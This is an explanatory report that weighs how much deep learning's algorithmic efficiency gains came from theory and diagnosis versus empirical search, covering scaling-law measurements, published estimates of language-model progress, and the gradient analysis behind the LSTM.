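# How much of deep learning's algorithmic progress came from understanding and how much from trial and error

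## What is being measured, and what counts as understanding

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train neural networks, large mathematical formulas full of adjustable numbers, on examples instead of programming the behaviour they want by hand. Each year researchers find methods that reach a given level of performance with less computation than before, a trend usually called algorithmic progress. Some of these methods came from theory, or from examining a network that wasn't working properly and finding out why. Others came from trying many variants and keeping whichever scored best. How much of the gains came from each source is an open question, and nobody appears to have published a direct measurement.

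Opinions on this question are easier to find than measurements. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue at length for theory but concede that practitioners train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles". Nguyen (2026), of Google DeepMind, writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that progress is often driven "less by explanatory theory than by large-scale experimentation". Both are impressions, though from people who know the field well. Turning an impression into a percentage requires a unit of progress and a rule for what counts as understanding. Most researchers use computation as the unit.

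### Training and what it costs

A deep learning system has four ingredients, in the list that Simon and colleagues give. The architecture is a formula that turns an input into an output, and it contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (a large language model has billions of them). The data are the examples. The task comes with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, so lower is better. Last comes the learning rule, which in its simplest form is

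new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss

For each parameter, the gradient measures how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Stepping in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in twenty gives a loss of 3.0. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text. The average can never reach zero, because even a perfect model could not fully predict text. This minimum is called the irreducible loss.

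Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Within one family of models the loss falls with compute along a remarkably regular curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is a scaling law. A typical one has the form

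L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, E the irreducible part, C the training compute, and A and α constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small modern transformers and obtained an α of 0.093. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor. Halving that loss takes roughly 1,700 times the compute. Small improvements in loss can thus be worth enormous amounts of computation, which is a good reason not to report progress in units of loss.

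### Measuring a gain in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, faced a version of this problem. One technique raised scores on a mathematics test, another lowered the loss on ordinary text, and the two gains had no common unit. They therefore expressed every gain in compute. They compare a model trained as well as possible with compute C and without the new technique to a model that uses the same C and the technique. They then estimate C′, the compute that the old approach would need to match the second model. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. They devised this method for improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but it works just as well for changes to training itself.

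Suppose an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0, and a new one needs half as much, 5 × 10¹⁹. The new method's efficiency gain is 2. A laboratory can use it to reach the same loss with less compute, or it can use the full 10²⁰ FLOP and reach the loss that the old method would have reached with 2 × 10²⁰. In the second case, 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP is the laboratory's effective compute, which the research organisation Epoch AI defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by the actual training compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Actual compute rose about 10,000-fold, and an assumed threefold efficiency gain per year over four years contributes another factor of about 80, so effective compute grew about 800,000-fold on those figures.

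Another way to measure progress is to fix a target level of performance and track how much compute is needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), using the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, as the target. Either way, the measurement can include improvements that few people would call algorithmic. Cleaner training text, for example, also reduces the compute needed, and Epoch AI counts it, though it says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for that reason.

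The gain from a new method can vary with model size. Suppose the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) under the old method and C^(−b) under the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives a gain proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the compute the old method uses. If a equals b, the gain is constant, or scale-invariant, and the two methods trace parallel lines on a chart with logarithmic axes. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute and is scale-dependent. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.5. A claim that some method "saves a factor of ten" is incomplete without a scale, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number.

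### Adding up gains that multiply

If one innovation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 and another cuts it by a factor of 2, together they cut it by a factor of 20, provided their effects are independent. This is because the second innovation halves the compute still needed after the first.

Suppose a 10× innovation and a 2× innovation together cut the compute needed to train a model from 100 units to 5. If the 10× innovation comes first, it saves 90 units and the 2× innovation saves 5. If the 2× innovation comes first, it saves 50 units and the 10× innovation saves 45. The saving attributed to each innovation therefore depends on the order in which they arrive. Logarithms remove this dependence, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The natural logarithm of the combined 20× gain is 3.00, of which the 10× innovation contributes 2.30 and the 2× innovation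 0.69, so their log shares are 77% and 23% in either order.

From there it is a short step to a formula for the question at hand. Let gᵢ be the gain from innovation i, and let uᵢ be the credit that understanding deserves for it, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Then

share of understanding = Σ uᵢ ln(gᵢ) / Σ ln(gᵢ)

If the 10× innovation came entirely from theory and the 2× one entirely from trial and error, theory's share is 77%. If the sources are reversed, its share is 23%. If half the credit for the 10× innovation and all the credit for the 2× one go to theory, its share is (0.5 × 2.30 + 0.69) / 3.00, or about 62%. The gains can be measured in principle, but assigning credit is a matter of judgement, and different rules for doing so can produce very different totals.

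The calculated share of understanding also depends on scale. If the 10× gain grows to 40× at larger budgets, the share in the first of those cases rises from 77% to 84%, although nobody has understood anything new.

The assumption that gains multiply is also somewhat suspect. Most estimates of individual gains come from ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component and measure how much worse the model performs. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several components of a modern transformer, and also compared the complete model with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before it. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. They suggest that reverting one component at a time makes each one look more important than it was, much as a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model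 T.

Overlap between gains changes the share only if it shrinks some ln(gᵢ) by a larger proportion than others. A uniform shrinkage cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Gundlach and colleagues scale down only the modest gains from their ablations, which gives more weight to the large architectural changes. The share then depends more on what one believes about the origin of those changes.

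### Three routes to an innovation

The learning rate is a useful example because people have set it in many different ways. Too low a rate wastes compute, too high a rate makes training diverge, and the best value changes with model size.

The obvious way to choose a learning rate is to train the model at eight different rates and keep the one with the lowest loss. This is empirical search, which means trying variants and keeping those that score best, with no prior reason that singles out the winner. The experimenter could not have predicted from prior knowledge that the fifth rate would beat the fourth. Still, experience guided the choice of the eight candidates, and search is almost never entirely free of such guidance.

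In their own experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, estimated the best rate for each width, and fitted a line through the results on logarithmic axes. They then used the line to choose rates for other sizes. This is systematic measurement, which means fitting a quantitative regularity from planned experiments and acting on its prediction. They could do this without knowing why the line has the slope it does.

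In this report, understanding means a theoretical derivation, or a diagnosis of how a model behaves, that came before an innovation and pointed to it. For example, mathematicians who study networks in the limit of infinite width have derived how the best learning rate should change as a network gets wider, and Nguyen counts this among the few theories in the field with real predictive power. Someone who adopts the rule because of the derivation has used understanding. So has an engineer who notices that the early layers of a network have stopped learning, traces the fault to a shrinking gradient and redesigns the connections to fix it, even without a theorem.

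Both conditions in that definition matter. Nguyen notes that several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour in deep learning, and that researchers propose many of them only once the behaviour is known. An explanation that comes after a method may be excellent science, but it cannot have produced the method. The explanation must also have pointed to the innovation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that much of the practical value of studying puzzling behaviour in networks came from by-products of the research rather than from solving the puzzle. Some of those by-products followed from what the researchers had learned, so they count as progress from understanding. A trick that someone stumbled on while investigating something else looks more like search.

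Systematic measurement is hard to classify as either understanding or trial and error. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, regularities that people found in data and only later derived from deeper principles. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Similarly, Kepler could predict where Mars would be but could not explain why in terms that Newton would have accepted. Nguyen counts both prediction and explanation as criteria for scientific understanding, and scaling laws do well on the first and badly on the second. For an innovation that came from a scaling law, a strict judge would set u at 0 and a generous one would set it at 1. Keeping measurement as a separate category lets readers with either view calculate their own total.

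### Where the question arose

The argument about human insight in AI is much older than today's language models, but its usual reference point is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). Looking back over 70 years of research, Sutton concluded that general methods that use ever more computation win in the end, by a large margin. Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a machine built on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Search and learning succeeded in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that incorporated knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Each time, building in knowledge helped in the short run and satisfied the researchers, but progress then plateaued, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.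 Sutton allows that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but thinks they tend to in practice.

All these examples involve knowledge of the subject matter, such as how chess works or how people talk. Sutton does not discuss knowledge of how learning systems behave. He also makes a claim about which methods win, and a method that scales well might still have come from either a derivation or a lucky guess.

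A worry about safety nevertheless led people to extend the bitter lesson to the study of networks. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside trained models, and many of its practitioners hope it will make AI safer. Some of them began to ask whether it might also make AI more powerful, in which case publishing it could do harm. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, warned about a new architecture whose designers had drawn on interpretability findings. One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but none of those advances had reached the best models or persisted as models grew. The commenter added that the bitter lesson applied to almost every attempt to build extra structure into networks. Asked for exceptions besides attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the commenter named three more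 pieces of structure that had lasted. The commenter also granted that a single advance that lasted could have a very large effect.

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, met the same scepticism often enough to write a reply, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He first gives a fair statement of the sceptics' case, that progress has been astounding in everything from data selection to architecture and interpretability does not seem prominent in any of it. He answers with a list of specific successes and a much bolder claim, that "all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave". He replies to those who cite Sutton that such analysis need not produce hand-crafted, specialised designs, and gives the example of how transformers keep track of word order. Researchers studied the limitations of the early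 schemes and found better ones, which helped make very long inputs possible when simply scaling up the old schemes would not have.

Potts uses "analysis" broadly, to include free-form, ad hoc work that draws on intuition and heuristic experimentation, and he calls this work interpretability. The sceptical commenter was talking only about advances that owed something to research on the insides of models, so they can both be right. Potts's claim is even compatible with the verdict of "trial and error rather than first principles", since an engineer who studies a failed training run and forms a hunch has done some analysis without reasoning from first principles. But such a broad definition makes the claim hard to disprove, because hardly anyone tries a variant without first looking at how the last one did. If we require that a diagnosis came first and pointed to the particular change, the claim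 can be tested against the history of an innovation.

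## Which innovations carry the measured gains

The formula for the share of understanding requires the gain from each innovation. Researchers began estimating the total gain in 2020, but attempts to divide it among particular innovations are newer and rougher.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown trained a series of image classifiers, mostly from public code, for *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and measured how much compute each classifier needed to match AlexNet, whose top five predictions include the correct label for 79.1% of images. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had seven years earlier, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the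 same period.

The models that held the record in between show roughly when the gain arrived. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, and two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, before EfficientNet took the record. On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet accounts for 39% of the total gain and EfficientNet for 15%. By their designers' accounts, these two models had very different origins. GoogLeNet's designers said their main inspiration was sparsity, the idea of leaving out most of the possible connections, and that theory suggested it. EfficientNet's designers gave much of the credit to architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs.

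Hernandez and Brown attributed the 44× gain to sparsity, architecture search, better-chosen model sizes and two techniques that make deep networks easier to train, batch normalization and residual connections. They gave firm numbers for few of these. They ran only some ablations and otherwise relied on what the original authors credited, though they warned that authors have an incentive to emphasise novelty. When they removed batch normalization from a ShuffleNet, they couldn't get the network to learn, so they had no ratio to report.

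The 44× total is fairly sensitive to how it is measured. AlexNet had 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the total would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of 2 to 4. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88%, which only the newest models reached, halved every 0.67 months.

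Measuring progress against a fixed target also leaves out the innovations that first made the target reachable. The 44× gain is measured from AlexNet, so it excludes the ideas behind AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown suspected that such first-time achievements account for more progress than the gains they could measure.

### Language models, 2014 to 2023

Nobody had retrained ten years of language models in the same way, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from published results. They collected about 230 models with a known size, amount of training data, date and score on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which both size and data become more effective every year:

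L = A / (N × e^(n × t))^a + B / (D × e^(d × t))^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The growth rates n and d describe algorithmic progress. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d even if a laboratory's budget stays the same.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this equation and kept those that best predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Their preferred version gave 8.4 months in the preprint and 6.1 months in the published paper.

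One halving every 7.5 months for nine years gives a gain of about 22,000×, the figure that later papers quote. Those papers usually date the gain from 2012, when the dataset begins, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014, the year of their earliest model with known training compute. They called the figure a naive extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×.

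Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding to their model a constant factor that multiplies the loss of every transformer. The best fit lowered the loss by 4.6%, a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×). On a log scale, that is about 20% of the total 22,000× gain (ln 7.2 / ln 22,000), with the ends of the interval giving 12% and 38%. The figure of about 60× sometimes given for the transformer may come from a different comparison. Hernandez and Brown, whom Ho and colleagues cite, found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

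Because of the constant factor, the transformer's estimated advantage barely grows with scale, from 6.6× at 10²² FLOP to 7.2× at 10²⁵. If the real advantage grows more than this, the extra growth is probably counted in the equation's general yearly trend. Ho and colleagues also tested versions in which the exponents could change. These fitted about as well as the preferred version, so the data could not settle the matter.

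### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× one innovation at a time. They measured a gain of 7.9× from an LSTM to a modern transformer in very small models, trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. They combined this with three values from other people's work: about 2× for mixture of experts (a design that runs only part of the network on each token), about 3× for better datasets and about 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The product is 76×, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

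Most of the gap closes at larger scale, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in their experiments. They extended both fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023, and got a total gain of about 3,360×.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Where the number comes from | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | Small experiments, extrapolated | 72% |
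| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | Calculated from a published scaling law | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | Small experiments and other people's estimates | 12% |

These shares are calculated from the logarithms 5.86, 1.31 and 0.96. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×, and the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference still does.

Chinchilla was a 2022 language model whose developers found that earlier transformers had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7× without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla scaling law and worked out how much compute the older rule, Kaplan scaling, would have wasted. The 352× in the first row also depends on this calculation. The extrapolated curves put a well-proportioned early transformer about 1,300× ahead of the LSTM, and dividing that by the penalty for bad proportions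 gives 352×. The 2.6× is close to the product of 2× for mixture of experts and the 1.33× that they measured for four refinements of the early transformer together.

Only the last row rests mainly on comparisons at a scale where someone trained both alternatives. The first row, with nearly three quarters of the weight, comes from extrapolating a line. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. The total then ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

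The shares vary much less than the total. If the other two gains stay the same, the transformer's share is 63% at the bottom of that range and 78% at the top. So although the total is uncertain by a factor of 74, the largest share is uncertain by only 15 percentage points, which is what matters when calculating shares.

A more serious problem is that the table's 3,360× total excludes improvements in training data and tokenization. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000×, and Gundlach and colleagues name data selection as one of several possible reasons. If the missing 6.5× is real, it would have a log share of 19%, and the transformer would fall to 59%, the Chinchilla correction to 13% and the rest of the table to 10%. The transformer would still be the largest item by far, but the second largest would be a gain whose sources nobody knows.

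### The choice of baseline

Suppose a company trains a larger modern transformer with mixture of experts every year and changes nothing else. In the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the gap widens with size. The gain over a dense transformer, which lacks mixture of experts, stays at 2×. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the reference would therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress even though the company's algorithms haven't changed.

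In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suspects that an effect of this kind explains most of the 8-month halving time. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, he writes, the method of Ho and colleagues would show a tenfold improvement between those years even if nobody had invented anything.

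One commenter doubted this because Ho and colleagues had models of many sizes from the same years, so the fit should show no progress if later models did no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. That is correct in principle, but the commenter added that date and compute rise together so closely in these data that the results are very noisy.

The choice of baseline affects each innovation's share of the gain as well as the measured speed of progress. The transformer's 72% share is for progress since the LSTM. If the baseline is instead a transformer built by the Kaplan rule, only the other two rows remain, with a total gain of 9.6×. The Chinchilla correction then accounts for 58% of the log gain and everything else for 42%. Two people could therefore agree on where every innovation came from and still report very different shares for understanding, because one started counting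 in 2012 and the other in 2020.

### Doubts about the totals

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies a weakness that affects the statistical approach whichever baseline is used. Ho and colleagues assume in their equation that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. In reality some laboratories have better algorithms, and they take this into account when choosing how much data and compute to use.

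The error can go in either direction. The laboratories with the best algorithms may also have the largest datasets, since both take good engineers. The fit then attributes some of the algorithms' gains to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a laboratory with better algorithms may already be ahead and see no need for a huge dataset, which leads to an overestimate. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between hidden algorithm quality and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

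He also hints that Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the rate of progress. In experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, the exponent that links loss to data is about 0.37, whereas they obtained about 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing a yearly trend by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast.

Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, with good reason. Dividing the growth rate of the whole estimate by nine would turn 22,000× into about 3×, which is less than the 7.9× that Gundlach and colleagues measured on tiny models. Ho and colleagues also left the irreducible loss out of their preferred equation. This lowers the fitted exponent and the yearly trend in about the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changes, and some of the difference between 0.37 and 0.04 probably doesn't distort the estimate. The general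 objection still holds, and the only clean way to avoid it is to run experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the literature in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI and criticized his own work. He describes Whitfill's point as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The error bars of the published estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. For the 2024 study alone, he now gives 3× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×. His best guess for all of training, including the stages after the main run, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says this guess could easily change.

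More data has not narrowed the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared. Ho's review lists the resulting rate as 6× a year, with an interval of 2× to 50×. Like the other estimates of its kind, this is a rate for the whole field and does not separate the contributions of particular innovations.

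Ho then asks what could have improved so fast. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent innovations both explain part of the gain, but he isn't sure that they account for all of it. He is sympathetic to the work of Gundlach and colleagues but wary of it. Their LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so any figure for a leading model requires extrapolating across about five more orders of magnitude, and the slope might change over that range.

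### What remains after the transformer

Byrnes sets aside the transformer and the choice of good settings for it, in which he includes the Chinchilla correction. He guesses that everything else in the core learning method has brought a gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He reaches this by allowing up to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guessed 2× for tricks they did not test.

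He keeps several other kinds of improvement separate. Some let models handle much longer inputs, and he does not know how to quantify them. Others make better use of a particular chip, which saves money but is limited, since no chip can be in use more than 100% of the time. Better data is another category, as are new kinds of training, such as learning from human ratings, that he thinks efficiency does not capture well.

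Byrnes checked this picture against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train. Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the factor of 600 might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from better data. Excluding hardware, better data would account for 45% of the gain on a log scale, learning methods for 35% and use of the chips for 20%.

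Byrnes chose these factors so that they multiply to 600, and he claims only that his account is consistent with the result. Other combinations would fit equally well. But the example is useful because both models are transformers. When the architecture is the same, data, which the table above omits, may well be the largest factor.

Several readers thought Byrnes had set the figure too low. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and estimated the gain from one of them, an optimizer called Muon, at about 2×. Another asked whether experiments on such small models could detect the benefits. A co-author replied that the paper covers only 2012 to the first half of 2023, and that the newer techniques are important but outside its scope. The 12% for "everything else" therefore applies to that period, and a table that ran to the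 end of 2026 might well look different.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, give small changes more credit. They sorted the past decade's major innovations into those whose benefit depends on compute, such as the transformer and mixture of experts, and those whose benefit does not. They tested several of them on two sizes of a small GPT-style model. They believe a large portion of the gains came from innovations that don't depend on compute, including rotary embeddings, which tell the model each word's position, and FlashAttention, which speeds up the transformer's central calculation.

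Part of this disagreement is about units. Gundlach and colleagues measure gains in FLOP, so they leave out FlashAttention, which saves time, energy and money but does not reduce the number of arithmetic operations. The disagreement over rotary embeddings is less puzzling, since the two groups found gains of 1.7× and 1.44×, both far smaller than 352×.

### Gains that belong to one company

All these weights describe published methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked instead how much of the efficiency is specific to particular companies. They used training compute, release period and developer to predict how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed the variation that these three factors could not explain to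 the individual models.

Progress shared by all developers raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times more efficiently than small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times more efficiently. Differences within companies were, on the whole, larger still. Even after adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times more efficient than one at the 10th.

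These advantages mattered little at the top of the rankings. The compute behind the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Efficiency mattered much more among small models, where the compute a major developer needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50.

Data, rather than a secret algorithm, may explain much of the factor of 60. Mertens and colleagues calculate a model's compute from its own size and training text, so when a small model learns from text written by a larger one, they don't count the larger model's compute. Ho's review cites Microsoft's Phi models as a good example of what such synthetic text can do. Fine-tuning towards the kind of question on the test would also look like a better algorithm. On a test of difficult mathematics, where some developers may have made a special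 effort, the spread within companies is 186-fold rather than 41-fold.

These private gains are large, but outsiders cannot tell whether they came from understanding or trial and error unless companies publish what their engineers tried and why. Mertens and colleagues can estimate how efficient a company's models are, but their method cannot identify which changes made them so.

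## Gradient-flow analysis, the LSTM and residual networks

The public record of why researchers chose a design is much better for older architectures. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is the usual example of an architecture that came out of mathematical analysis. Its inventors published the analysis and the steps that led from it to the design. Some people trace residual connections, which the transformer also uses, to the same source, but that claim is much more contentious.

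### Why error signals vanish or explode

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The last word of a paragraph may depend on something in the first sentence, so training requires calculating how a change early in the sequence would have altered an error much later. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, does this by applying the chain rule backwards from the error, one step at a time.

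A single unit that feeds its output back to itself is enough to show the difficulty. Its value at step t is

y(t) = f(w × y(t−1))

where w is a weight and f is an activation function, a fixed curve through which the unit passes its input. A small change in y(t−1) changes y(t) by w × f′(t) times as much, where f′(t) is the slope of the curve at that step. Over q steps these factors multiply, so an error signal that travels back from step t to step t−q shrinks or grows by

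w f′(t) × w f′(t−1) × … × w f′(t−q+1)

If every factor is 0.9, a hundred steps leave 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the signal, or about 0.00003, and the network learns almost nothing from distant events. If every factor is 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold and the network's weights change erratically. Even a factor of 0.99, which preserves 37% of the signal over 100 steps, leaves only 0.00004 of it after 1,000.

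Sepp Hochreiter worked this out in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, where Jürgen Schmidhuber supervised him. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) outlines his derivation for a full network. In a network of n units, an error travelling back q time steps from one unit to another can take n^(q−1) paths. Each path contributes a product of q factors like the one above, and the total signal is the sum of these products. Adding units doesn't necessarily strengthen the signal, because the products can have opposite signs.

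The derivation also shows why the obvious fixes, larger weights and a higher learning rate, fail. The standard activation function then was the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 0.25. Any weight smaller than 4 in absolute value therefore gives a factor below 1, and with a weight of 1, ten steps shrink the signal to a millionth or less. Larger weights push the unit towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate amplifies signals from recent and distant steps equally, so the recent ones still dominate. Someone tuning the initial weights and the learning rate by trial and error could have spent a long time without success.

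According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 ++ Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (Schmidhuber, 2013), experiments had shown by the early 1990s that backpropagation struggled with deep and recurrent networks, and Hochreiter then found the reason.

### From the derivation to the memory cell

Suppose we want the error signal through a unit to stay exactly constant. Every factor must then equal 1, so

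w × f′(x) = 1 for every input x

Integrating gives f(x) = x/w, so the activation function must be linear. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber chose the simplest case, f(x) = x and w = 1. The unit then copies its own value from one step to the next and passes the error back undiminished over any number of steps. They called this the constant error carrousel and made it the central feature of the LSTM.

This step leaves almost nothing to trial and error. Other choices, such as w = 2 with f(x) = x/2, have the same effect. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, credits the 1991 thesis with both this principle and the diagnosis. The 1997 paper is consistent with that, since it cites the thesis for evidence that a bare self-connection works only on certain simple problems.

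The bare version fails because the unit also has connections to the rest of the network. A single incoming weight has to let a useful input in at one moment and keep irrelevant inputs out at every later moment, so training pulls it in both directions. The outgoing weight has the same trouble, since it must read the stored value when the value is useful and keep it from disturbing other units when it is not. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave each conflict its own remedy, a gate, which is a small learned unit whose output lies between 0 and 1:

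s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

output(t) = o(t) × h(s(t))

Here s is the stored value, g(t) is the new input after a nonlinear function has been applied to it, and h is another nonlinear function. The input gate i(t) controls what enters the cell, and the output gate o(t) controls what leaves. The argument for the gates is less rigorous than the one for the carrousel, since it rests on how conflicting updates would behave during training, and no theorem requires this particular solution. Still, each gate was designed to fix a specific fault identified in advance. In experiments on artificial data, the resulting network learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

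The analysis alone did not lead everyone to the LSTM. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a very similar analysis in 1994 but investigated quite different remedies, among them simulated annealing and a form of random search. Another group had already tried something close to the LSTM's core in 1993, adding each new input to a unit's old value. Without the gates that made this approach useful in the LSTM, the inputs tended to disturb what the unit had stored.

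Schmidhuber had an earlier remedy, a stack of recurrent networks in which each network learns to predict its next input and passes up only the inputs it failed to predict. *Five Months in Munich*, a 2026 newsletter article by akmaier, dates the report on that system to 30 April 1991 and Hochreiter's thesis to 15 June. By 1993 the stack could handle a task of 1,200 steps, but it depended on sequences with predictable stretches and got worse as noise increased. The LSTM did not have this weakness. This is only one comparison, but the remedy that followed the formal analysis was the more general one.

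The 1997 LSTM paper itself presents the gradient analysis first and derives the cell from it, so we don't have to rely on the inventors' later accounts of their motives, which deserve some suspicion. Schmidhuber also wrote that the gradient problem had motivated all his group's later work on deep learning in the 1990s and 2000s. He wrote this in 2013, two years before the dispute over residual networks gave him a new reason to say it.

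The 1997 LSTM paper contains a useful warning about benchmarks. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that they could solve many of the problems used to test rival methods faster than those methods did, by drawing all the weights at random until a network classified every training sequence correctly. They concluded that the problems were too easy.

### The forget gate and what later tinkering added

The LSTM that most people use is not quite the one from 1997. In 1999 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate, f(t), which lets the cell clear its own memory:

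s(t) = f(t) × s(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

The forget gate allowed the network to learn from continual streams of input, where nobody marks the point at which an old memory stops mattering. It also reintroduced the factor that the derivation had removed. If the gate stays at 0.9 for a hundred steps, the direct error signal again falls to 0.00003. Gers and his co-authors therefore proposed starting training with the gates biased towards remembering. The forget gate addresses a specific shortcoming but departs from the principle of constant error flow, and nobody could have deduced from the 1991 analysis alone that the trade was worth making.

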